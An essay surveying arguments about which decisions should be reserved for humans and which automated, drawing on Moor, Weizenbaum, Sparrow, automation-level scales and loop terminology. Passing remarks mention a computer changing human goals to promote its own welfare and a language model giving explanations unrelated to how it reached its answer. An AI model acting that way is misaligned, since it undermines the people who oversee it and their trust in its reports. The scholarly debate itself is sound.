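# Which decisions should stay with humans and which can be automated

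## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Software now makes, or helps make, many choices that people once made alone, and philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about which ones people should keep making. The common answer is to divide them by subject, so that humans keep surgery, court judgments and other matters of life and death, while machines can handle routing, dispatch and most daily operations.

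A surgeon has a 79-year-old patient with a swelling in the main artery of his abdomen. The swelling may burst and kill him, but surgery to repair it may also kill him. At a parcel depot, a program assigns four thousand parcels to thirty vans before six every morning, and nobody looks at most of the assignments. Most people would let the program assign the parcels but would want the surgeon to decide whether to operate.

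Their reasons are easy to guess. A badly assigned parcel wastes some fuel and arrives late, and the depot can try again the next day. Nobody can undo a fatal operation, and the family will want a person who can explain it and answer for it. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) grouped such reasons under four headings: how much people care about doing the task themselves, how difficult it is, how much is at risk, and how far they trust the machine. They collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life, and asked American online workers how much of a task they would hand over, from nothing (1) to everything (4). Of the four, trust was most closely related to the answers. The answers fit the common view only in part, because respondents seldom wanted full automation. No task averaged 3.5 or more, and the most popular arrangement was for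 a human to lead with a machine's help. The survey had about ten answers per task and predates the present generation of AI, so it is a better guide to people's reasons than to where they would draw the line today.

The common view separates life-and-death decisions from operational ones. A life-and-death decision is a choice that can foreseeably end, save or gravely damage a person's life, which includes imposing a long prison sentence. An operational decision is a frequent choice about how to carry out an agreed aim, such as which van takes which parcel. A choice can be both, such as which ambulance goes to which patient. A reserved decision is one that a rule or principle keeps for a human, regardless of what a machine could do.

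### What a decision is

The philosopher James Moor set out much of the vocabulary in an early paper on the subject, *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He separated two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means arriving at an option, regardless of what led to it, so someone who picks any card in a card trick has decided. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out the possible courses of action, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis.

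Moor needed the distinction to answer people who thought that a computer decides only in the way a tossed coin does. His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games, until it beat a champion. A person who played like that would be deciding in the broad sense, and Moor saw no reason to describe the program differently. Some critics replied that a real decision has to be conscious. Moor answered that drivers in heavy traffic make complicated choices while thinking about something else.

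Moor also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from being in the right position and holding the authority. Ability is a matter of fact that people can test, while power is something they grant, and Moor warned that whoever delegates the power to decide delegates control. He also used the president to answer the objection that computers never decide because humans merely use them to decide. Voters use a president to make decisions too, he argued, and the president still makes them.

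The surgeon's hospital might own a program that forecasts better than she does which patients will survive an operation. The program would have much of the ability to decide well but no power to decide. A new shift manager at the depot, who can move parcels between vans by hand, has the power but perhaps not much ability. Reserving a decision for humans means withholding the power from machines however able they are, so the dispute is mostly about whether a machine with enough ability should ever be given the power.

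### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor observed that the way to judge a machine's ability to make a decision depends on the decision. When the standards are clear, people can class each decision, or each series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. In his example of betting on horses, people can judge a bettor by the record of wins and losses over enough races, whatever the bettor's reasons. Reasons matter only when the record is missing or people distrust it.

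Under fuzzy standards, at least some of the possible decisions are hard to class as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is choosing a career. A woman who became a teacher cannot relive the same twenty years as an engineer to compare the two careers. Such a decision has to be judged by the reasons for it, much as we can check why a professor gave a particular grade but cannot count how many of the professor's grades were "correct". Moor treated the two kinds of standard as the ends of a range, with many decisions in between.

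Moor thought a machine could pass the fuzzy kind of test as well, and cited MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. Experts disagree about some of these treatments, so its advice could not always be scored as simply right or wrong. But MYCIN worked from more than 200 explicit rules and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. MYCIN supports Moor's argument better than a current example would, because its explanations cited the rules it had actually used, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

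The parcels lie close to the clear end. The depot can count late deliveries and kilometres driven and compare them with last month's, although someone first had to decide how many late parcels a litre of fuel is worth. The operation is harder to place because one patient's survival or death does not show whether operating was the right decision. A patient who dies in surgery might have died the next day without it, when the artery burst, and one who survives might have done as well without surgery. Results from several hundred patients make a useful record, but no record can show whether a dangerous operation is worth a few more years to this particular man, who is frail and hates hospitals.

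### Stages and levels

Engineers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, divide Moor's broad sense more finely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, listed four functions that a machine can perform as gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The step from analysis to selection matters most here. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, explain that analysis only infers something from the data, whereas selection requires assumptions, stated or unstated, about the value of the various costs and outcomes. Their examples of software at the selection stage are route planning and support for medical diagnosis, so the van and patient cases both belong to this stage.

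At each stage the machine can do more or less. The oldest way to decide how much was to ask whether humans or machines do it better. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, recounts that in 1951 a committee preparing for a national air traffic control system in the United States listed what humans and machines are each good at. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, instead introduced a scale of how much the machine does. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The form of the scale that became standard has ten levels.

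| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Lays out every option |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it selects to do so |
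| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the person |

Cummings notes that the scale is mainly about authority, meaning who makes the final decision. In Moor's terms, it divides the power to decide into steps.

The surgeon's case shows how the level of automation can differ from stage to stage. Suppose her hospital uses software for some of the work. At the gathering stage, a scanner takes the images and a program measures the artery and files the result, which is about level 7, although a nurse still has to ask the man how he has been. At the analysis stage, another program estimates his chance of a burst artery within a year and his chance of dying in surgery. The surgeon reads both figures and can disregard them, so this is level 4. At the selection stage, the hospital might have no software (level 1) or a program that recommends operating or waiting (level 4). The surgeon then performs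 the operation herself, at level 1. The question "Is this decision automated?" therefore needs a separate answer for each of the four stages, and the hospital could change any of those answers by buying or switching off a program. The depot's "automated" dispatch is also only partly automated, because a driver still carries the box up the stairs.

Regulators have expressed the common view in terms of these levels. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, recommends that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, a machine should do no more than suggest a preferred option. The recommended limit for these tasks is therefore level 4, whatever the profession. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, doubt that the scale predicts much or gives designers useful guidance. Their criticism is about design, though, and the levels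 remain a compact way to record who makes the final decision.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a newer scale for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. They name its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can build a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action, which is an engineering example of Moor's gap between ability and power. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, already uses the five levels.

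### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses three phrases instead of the ten levels. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each of the machine's decisions before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without human involvement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where people's feedback helps to train the model. The strictest definition comes from the weapons debate. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on military AI, cites the definition in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which covers robots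 that can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command".

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the image of a loop more confusing than helpful and replace it with a causal test. A human in the loop is a gate, meaning the system produces no decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a switch, meaning the system produces a decision by default, but the person can block or change it. A required signature is a gate even if signing has become routine. On the ten-level scale, the human changes from a gate to a switch between levels 5 and 6, though the scale presents this as just one more step. If the surgeon falls asleep at her desk, the patient has his operation at level 6 but not at level 5.

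Baum and Laux also distinguish people on the loop by when they act. One person watches live and can stop a decision before it takes effect. Another reads the logs every week, too late to change past decisions but in time to correct later ones. A third sets limits in advance and revises them as results come in. A single car can combine several arrangements. It may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts the driver in the loop. It may choose its own route unless the driver overrides it by choosing another. In an emergency it brakes faster than any driver could intervene, so the driver's only influence is a sensitivity setting chosen beforehand.

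Not all authors use the terms this way. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, a human factors paper, Kaber and Endsley class monitoring as out-of-the-loop work, including the job of accepting or rejecting a computer's actions. A surgeon who only approved a program's recommendations would therefore be in the loop for Baum and Laux, who are describing what her approval causes, but out of it for Kaber and Endsley, who are describing how actively she is working. Lubars and Tan use "human in the loop" in a third way, to mean that the AI leads and the person assists.

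There are three main views on which decisions people should keep for themselves. The first, which Moor attributes to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, is that humans should make some decisions no matter how good machines become. The second, close to Moor's own, is that whoever decides better should decide, whether human or machine. The third is that the answer depends on features of the decision itself, such as whether anyone can check or undo it, and that its field, such as medicine, law or logistics, does not settle the matter.

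## The view that some decisions belong to humans however good the machine

People who hold this view can grant that a machine would decide better than any human and still refuse to let it decide. Henderson (2019) suggested in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?* that it may be intrinsically important to keep a human in the loop for some classes of decision, even when machines are at least as smart as people in every area of thought. An argument for reserving a decision on principle has to hold even if the machine is right more often than the surgeon or the judge. This rules out many familiar complaints, such as that a machine judge makes mistakes or treats some defendants worse than others, because a better machine would fix those problems.

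Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five arguments for this view. They depend on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

### Right answers on the wrong basis

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but ought not to be given such tasks. He allowed that a computer might sometimes get the answer right, but held that it could only ever do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In the 1960s he had written the chatbot ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning whatever the user typed into a question. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA, recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally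 involved with the program.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by one of the founders of artificial intelligence, Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer's experience of the world must differ from that of someone who grew up among other people, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his book of the same name, describes his distinction between deciding, which is calculation that people can program, and choosing, which takes judgment and can draw on emotions. In these terms, Samuel's checkers program, which Moor credited with deciding in the broad sense, only calculated.

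Moor answered that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. There may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to decide, but a well-informed outsider can still decide competently. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anybody in the community she visits, and a computer that will never have a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also found the word "bases" unclear. If it means the machine's internal workings, a machine that outperforms people will very likely work differently from them, which is no reason in itself to reject its decisions. If it means the reasons the machine can offer, Weizenbaum had not shown that these would always be unacceptable. Judging and psychiatry have fuzzy standards, so people would test a machine by its reasons, and a machine might conceivably support a verdict with detailed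 precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor did not predict that this would happen, but he argued that nothing rules it out.

That test is weaker for a language model, because the reasons it states may not be the ones behind its verdict. But human judges also rationalise, and appeal courts still find their written reasons worth reading.

Weizenbaum worried about more than the machine's competence. McCarthy saw no reason to object to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. He believed that machine therapy would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would do the culture too much harm. Moor's informed outsider does not answer this objection, because the harm would come from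 what the treatment taught patients about themselves, however skilful it was. But the objection depends on a prediction, and if patients of a machine therapist turned out to think no less of themselves, it would no longer be a reason to reserve the task for humans.

Weizenbaum's other predictions are a reason for some caution here. The commentator Stephen Downes thinks Weizenbaum's case for moral limits on science is stronger than his tests for where to draw them. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to reject work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, and work with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. He reasonably feared that governments would use speech recognition to listen in on people. But people now routinely dictate messages to their phones, and few of them would say that nobody should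 have built the technology. Disgust and foreboding may well be signs of real harm, but somebody still has to weigh that harm against the benefits.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity concerns what a decider owes the person whose life is at stake. On this view, anything that cannot understand what death, prison or illness means to a person should not kill, jail or refuse to treat anyone.

The broadest official support for such a rule is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, although they apply it voluntarily. It states that "final human determination should apply" where a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death. A later paragraph contains the better-known statement that "As a rule, life and death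 decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The first provision covers more decisions, since many that threaten nobody's life are hard to reverse, such as felling an old wood. The second allows exceptions through the words "as a rule". The text just before it acknowledges that people may sometimes rely on AI because it is more effective, and that ceding control "in limited contexts" remains a human decision. A government that let machines act alone in some emergencies could quote that passage in its defence.

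The Recommendation treats human dignity, meaning the intrinsic and equal worth of every individual, as the foundation of human rights, but neither rule appears in its passage on dignity. The rule on final human determination comes under proportionality and the avoidance of harm. The rule on life and death comes under human oversight, right after a provision that states should always be able to trace responsibility to a person or a legal entity. The member states could therefore have agreed on these rules without agreeing that dignity was the reason for them.

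Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers during the industrial revolution. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported that when he presented it ten days later, he warned in particular against increasingly autonomous weapons and algorithmic decisions that may deny people healthcare, employment or security. Anyone who objects to a machine refusing a man treatment because it cannot grasp what the refusal means to him has much the same reason to object when it refuses him work, even though rejecting a job application is not a life-and-death decision.

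The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes this argument about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It starts from Thomas Nagel's account of the moral limits on what soldiers may do to an enemy. Nagel held that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him as a subject, who could recognise that it is aimed at him. Even a soldier about to shoot has this kind of relationship with his target, because he has to ask whether the man is a combatant, and in asking he acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be shot. Sparrow argued that this relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, and that in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target lives or dies, however accurate the weapon is.

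Sparrow raised the main objection himself. Unless the machine is a full moral agent, people can regard it as a tool, and the relationship is then between the officer who releases the weapon and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If respect is possible with those weapons, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with an autonomous one. Sparrow answered that the more a weapon's advocates praise its ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it only passes on the officer's intention. He conceded that some of the "autonomous" weapons then in early development would probably have no agency, and so would pass the intention on.

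Sparrow therefore rested the case partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse adds nothing to the enemy's suffering, but people count it as a war crime because it expresses disrespect. Whether an act expresses disrespect depends partly on how people at the time understand it. Citing a survey, Sparrow wrote that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill shows profound disrespect for human life, and he took that feeling as evidence that it does. But if people came to think it more respectful to leave such decisions to a careful machine than to a frightened nineteen-year-old, the same reasoning would support letting the machine decide.

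Other philosophers look at the killer's reasons instead of the relationship. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser hold that nobody can write moral reasoning down as a set of rules and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, so a weapon might do wrong even when it hits a legitimate target. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that their case fails and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. If the machine is a tool, the reasons that matter would be those of the people who built and released it.

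The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that human soldiers behave so badly in war that machines could one day do better, and that a machine that killed fewer civilians would be the ethical choice. Sparrow replied that nobody could justify negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other fighters typically kill three. People can expect soldiers not to kill civilians negligently at all, because soldiers have the power and freedom not to, even if they seldom meet that standard. This is a fair reply to an army choosing a weapon for its own convenience, but it is harder for a hospital to defend. A hospital that rejected a program that would have saved more of its patients, out of respect for them, would have to explain to some families why that respect mattered more than saving a life.

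### Responsibility

In 1972 Weizenbaum complained that humans were no longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left people with no basis for challenging it. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about war. In its example, an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Its orders and targeting were correct, but perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom a court should try in this case.

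He ruled out the programmers, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will go astray. But shells don't choose their targets, and the more a weapon really does, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer, in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it later proved innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

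Sparrow considers this decisive, because he thinks a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. He wrote that if nobody does, we treat our enemies like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to take the blame. He did not apply the argument to weapons of the time such as cruise missiles, which he regarded as similar to artillery. He agreed that requiring human approval before each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expected combat to become too fast for humans to stay involved.

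Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, noted that versions of this argument generally made up the central moral case in the policy debate, which by then included talks under a United Nations weapons convention. They thought the comparison with child soldiers proved the opposite. They accepted that there are real gaps in responsibility. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in Britain in 1993, nobody was fully responsible, assuming that their parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adult lieutenants who helped him are undoubtedly responsible for killings by the children they abducted and armed in central Africa. They argued that anyone who gives a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it is negligent and responsible for what follows. The same applies to those who send out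 a nearly autonomous weapon, who will usually include senior officers and politicians.

Simpson and Müller conceded a narrower gap, which they illustrated with a bridge. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, and making it stronger would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere, nobody is to blame. They call the degree of reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. For some products, people can check whether this level is met only by looking at many cases. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. Nobody can tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug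 meets that standard. The company that sells it is still responsible for the patient's hallucinations and may owe him compensation, but it deserves no blame if the drug is worth having overall.

By the same reasoning, an army could use robots that sometimes killed civilians, with nobody to blame for those deaths, if the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and the remaining risk were as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller add that public authorities have a duty to regulate the robots and are to blame for avoidable deaths if they do not.

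This reply seems to show that somebody can answer for what the machine does. A dead man's family can learn who sent the weapon, what standard it had to meet and whether it met it. They may not learn why it killed him in particular, beyond the fact that a certain rate of such errors was acceptable, and Sparrow thinks relatives are owed the reasons as well as a name. But families are already in that position when a patient dies after an operation and nobody did anything wrong. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow acknowledged that his argument about responsibility had been controversial, and suspected that it depended on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one he used there.

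The remaining requirement is about who decides to use the machine. Moor had already argued that computers may cause things but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility for them, so people must keep asking how competent a machine is and why it is better to use one. An accountable hospital can meet that requirement while its program makes thousands of individual decisions that no person looks at.

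### Liability to be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend role-reversibility, the ideal that those who judge others must themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that a neighbour could one day convict her. They say this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it part of how a people rules itself. They do not claim that this is why juries came into existence, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it. A machine does not meet this ideal, however well it judges, because it cannot go to prison. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The English judge Geoffrey Vos has discussed the right to a human judge, and role-reversibility is one possible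 ground for that right.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replied that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other, substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One of those ends might be to stop judges from imposing burdens they will never bear. Human judges would then need to be subject to the law, since otherwise they could favour people like themselves. A program has no group of its own to favour, although it can pick up favouritism from its data, and the legislators and voters who approve its rules would be subject to them. A democracy could therefore need role-reversibility when its judges are human but not when they are machines.

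Real judges may also face little risk of the penalties they impose. A prosperous judge who sentences burglars, for example, is very unlikely ever to stand trial for burglary. If formal liability is enough to pass the test, it gives the burglar little protection, but if the risk has to be real, many human judges fail along with the machines. Juries fit the ideal better because courts draw jurors from the same public as defendants.

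### Mercy and refusal

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that a humane legal system needs mercy, which nobody can automate even in principle. They trace the idea through the history of thought about criminal justice, from Anaximander to Aristotle to Seneca, and say that it gives a reason to keep human judgment even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense".

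The difficulty of automating mercy gives some support to the claim. If a programmer adds a rule to a sentencing program that gives defendants who look after a sick parent six months less, those defendants are entitled to the reduction and could appeal if the program left it out. Their sentences are shorter, but nobody has shown them mercy, because mercy requires someone who could rightly impose the full sentence and chooses to impose less. A program that reduced sentences at random would not be merciful either.

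The defendant may not care about the difference, since he is home six months earlier in either case. Human mercy is also uneven, since judges may feel it more readily for people who remind them of themselves, while the rule treats everyone with a sick parent alike. A defender of mercy can answer that the rule covers only the hardships its author thought of, which is a practical reason to have someone who can depart from the rules. But a sufficiently good machine might also learn to notice new hardships. The defender then has to argue that leniency is worth more when it comes from someone who knows what prison would be like, which is close to the argument from dignity.

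American prosecutors can decline to bring a case, and courts can seldom review their decision. Henderson thinks this decision may need a person, whereas a machine could take over the whole job of a defence lawyer. He suggests that robot prosecutors could be working within decades, as long as this one decision remains human, or at least role-reversible.

The same power exists wherever a rule needs people to carry it out. Jurors can acquit against the evidence, and a pilot can refuse to bomb the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example. A government that wants to do something monstrous usually needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. If machines did the work, it would need only the people who control the machines.

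Refusal can serve bad causes as well. All-white juries in the American South refused to convict white men who had murdered Black people, and a machine that applied the law as written would have convicted some of them. Engineers could also build machines to refuse certain orders, and such a machine might refuse more reliably than a scared conscript. But whoever can change the software can remove the refusal from every machine at once, whereas a government has to win over or replace human objectors one at a time. So the argument remains strong even when the machine is very capable. But it is partly an argument about consequences, so someone who expects more harm from bad refusals than from bad orders could accept all its premises and still prefer the machine.

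### Which decisions the arguments cover

None of these arguments gives the depot a reason to have a person assign its parcels. The argument from responsibility comes closest, because a schedule that keeps a driver at the wheel too long could kill someone. But in that case, the company that bought the program and set the drivers' hours would be responsible.

The arguments from dignity and mercy also apply to many routine decisions about people. Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapists applies to an ordinary weekly appointment, and Leo XIV's warning extends to job applications. A clerk who can waive a late fee has a small power of mercy. Such decisions are frequent, seldom fatal and often reversible. Anyone who accepts the arguments as they stand should therefore want people to make many decisions that the common view leaves to machines. The arguments distinguish decisions about people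 from decisions about things, which is different from distinguishing life-and-death decisions from operational ones.

Punishment has the most support as a decision for humans, because all five arguments apply to it, and role-reversibility and mercy were designed for it. The arguments from dignity, responsibility and the power to refuse also support leaving decisions to kill in war to humans. Role-reversibility fits these decisions poorly. A rule that those who kill must risk being killed in return would also forbid a human pilot to fire from a remotely controlled drone, so it is an objection to fighting at a distance, whether a human or a machine decides.

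The arguments for keeping decisions with humans apply less well to surgery than the common view suggests. UNESCO's rule, as worded, covers surgery, but most of the arguments that might justify the rule were made for judges and soldiers. Doctors don't have to be liable to the treatment they give, since nobody thinks a male obstetrician unfit to practise because he will never give birth. The argument from mercy doesn't apply either, because mercy presupposes a penalty and a surgeon is not punishing her patient. The argument from responsibility does apply, but Simpson and Müller's malaria drug example is already a medical case, and a hospital can answer for a program much as a company answers for a drug.

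Dignity matters in surgery mainly where the patient has no say. If the hospital refuses to operate on the 79-year-old, it imposes the decision on him, and he can reasonably want a person to face him and explain it. If the hospital offers the operation, he can accept or decline, and if he trusts the program's judgment more than the surgeon's, it would be strange to overrule him in the name of his dignity. Weizenbaum complained that many surgeons come to see everyone as an object, but he accepted that a surgeon needs some distance from the patient while operating. He asked that she not entirely lose sight of the patient as a whole person, and that nobody lead the patient to see himself as less than one. This is a reason for a person to talk with the man about whether a few more years are worth the risk, but a much weaker reason for a person to estimate the risk or make the incision.

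## The view that whoever decides better should decide

Somebody still has to estimate how likely the 79-year-old is to die in surgery, and on the second view it should be whoever estimates it best. People who hold this view think capability is most of what matters, and they want evidence of it from both machines and humans. By contrast, *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) maintains that some government decisions cannot legitimately pass to algorithms, "regardless of technical capability".

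### Moor's three maxims

Moor called himself an empiricist about computers. He argued that how well a computer performs an intellectual task is a matter of fact, and that people can gather evidence about it. For most tasks, nobody in 1979 knew whether computers would ever match humans. Moor thought both sides of the debate about artificial intelligence lacked the evidence for their claims. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's pioneers, had predicted in 1958 that machines would before long handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress "extremely unlikely". Moor pointed to DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. Reflecting on the nature of computers could not have shown people that DENDRAL was an expert on certain families of molecules, even by the standards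 of the best chemists, but no better than a novice in most of chemistry.

This view sets a high standard for machines too. Moor thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone had rigorously tested the computer. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when it had only identified the fifth with the least seniority. The computer can competently sort a list by date, and the spokesman uses that competence to hide that a manager chose the layoffs.

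Even when a machine is competent, people might have other reasons to keep a decision from it. Moor considered three maxims that might express such reasons and rejected all of them as general rules.

Moor saw some sense in the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, because people enjoy making many of the choices that affect their lives. A computer could competently choose which shoe a person puts on first in the morning, but the intrusion would make life worse. But people may also want to make medical decisions that a computer could make far better. Moor thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide if its diagnoses and treatments saved significantly more lives and reduced suffering.

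Moor did not specify whether it is the surgeon or the patient who wants to make these medical decisions. A surgeon's wish to decide counts for little against her patients' lives. But a patient who wants to decide is claiming a choice about his own body, and most people would let him refuse the operation even if the computer were right that he was making a mistake. Moor could accept this, since he counted freedom among the things to be weighed, but he would have to give it a great deal of weight.

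According to another maxim, computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Moor's counterexamples were certain kinds of factory work and long space flights. Such work can be so tedious, slow or risky that he thought it could be right to hand it to a computer even if the decisions became somewhat worse. The depot is a milder case. Assigning four thousand parcels by hand before six every morning would take all night, and sparing a person that job may be worth some extra kilometres of driving. "Whoever decides better should decide" is only roughly Moor's view, because he judged the results of the whole arrangement, including the effects on the people doing the work, and so could sometimes prefer the worse decider.

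Moor found the third maxim the most reasonable. It forbids computers to make any decision that humans cannot override, and science fiction about machines enslaving people has made it popular. But he asked readers to suppose that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers, and that the accident rate soared whenever people overrode them. That would be a persuasive argument for not letting people override them. This was a thought experiment in 1979, but driverless taxis now carry passengers, and people can use their crash records to test part of it.

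The argument shows only that the passenger should have no override. Moor's demand that people keep questioning a computer's competence would mean little if nobody could take the cars off the road when the computer proved incompetent. So a passenger might have no brake pedal while a regulator could still withdraw the whole fleet. The regulator's power matters more with machines than with human drivers, because a software fault may be in every car at once.

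### The one decision Moor kept for people

Instead of the maxims, Moor proposed asking in each situation whether using a computer would better promote our values and accomplish our goals. He concluded that the only decisions computers should never make are what our basic goals and values should be and which of them should take priority. His examples of basic goals included promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge other decisions by these goals, but by definition they have no further goals by which to judge the basic ones, so no record of success could show that a computer was good at choosing them. People also want computers to work for human ends, so they have an obvious reason to stop a computer from changing those ends, for example by promoting its own welfare to people's detriment.

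Moor thought this ruled out very little, because people seldom change their basic goals. He accepted that computers might one day be better than humans at making the major decisions about running society, and that human life might be much better as a result.

Deborah Johnson (2025) argued in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that nobody can keep to Moor's prohibition, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision making. For example, any rate at which the depot's program trades late parcels against fuel ranks one goal against another. If nobody sets the rate deliberately, the program will still behave as if it had one. Moor can't easily reply that such rankings are too minor to count, because his prohibition explicitly covered priorities among values.

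His favourite example, Samuel's checkers program, makes the problem hard to see because the program changed the weights in its own formula to win, and nobody disputes what winning at checkers is. A program that learned from thousands of past sentences how much a defendant's youth should count would also adjust its weights, but there is no agreed result to adjust them toward. It would take its priority from the judges who passed those sentences, and perhaps none of them ever chose it.

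A defender of Moor could answer that people can inspect such weights and change them, though this may be practical only for some decisions. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses choices between incommensurable options, which no common scale can rank. It notes that ordinary programs have long made such choices for people, who so far seem happy with this. AI agents make the problem more pressing because they are more general and work under less supervision. The paper recommends paying most attention where an agent does not have to choose often or fast. It does not propose that humans take back every hard choice, since a self-driving car may face many of them on a single drive. Where time is short, developers and users have to face the trade-offs themselves.

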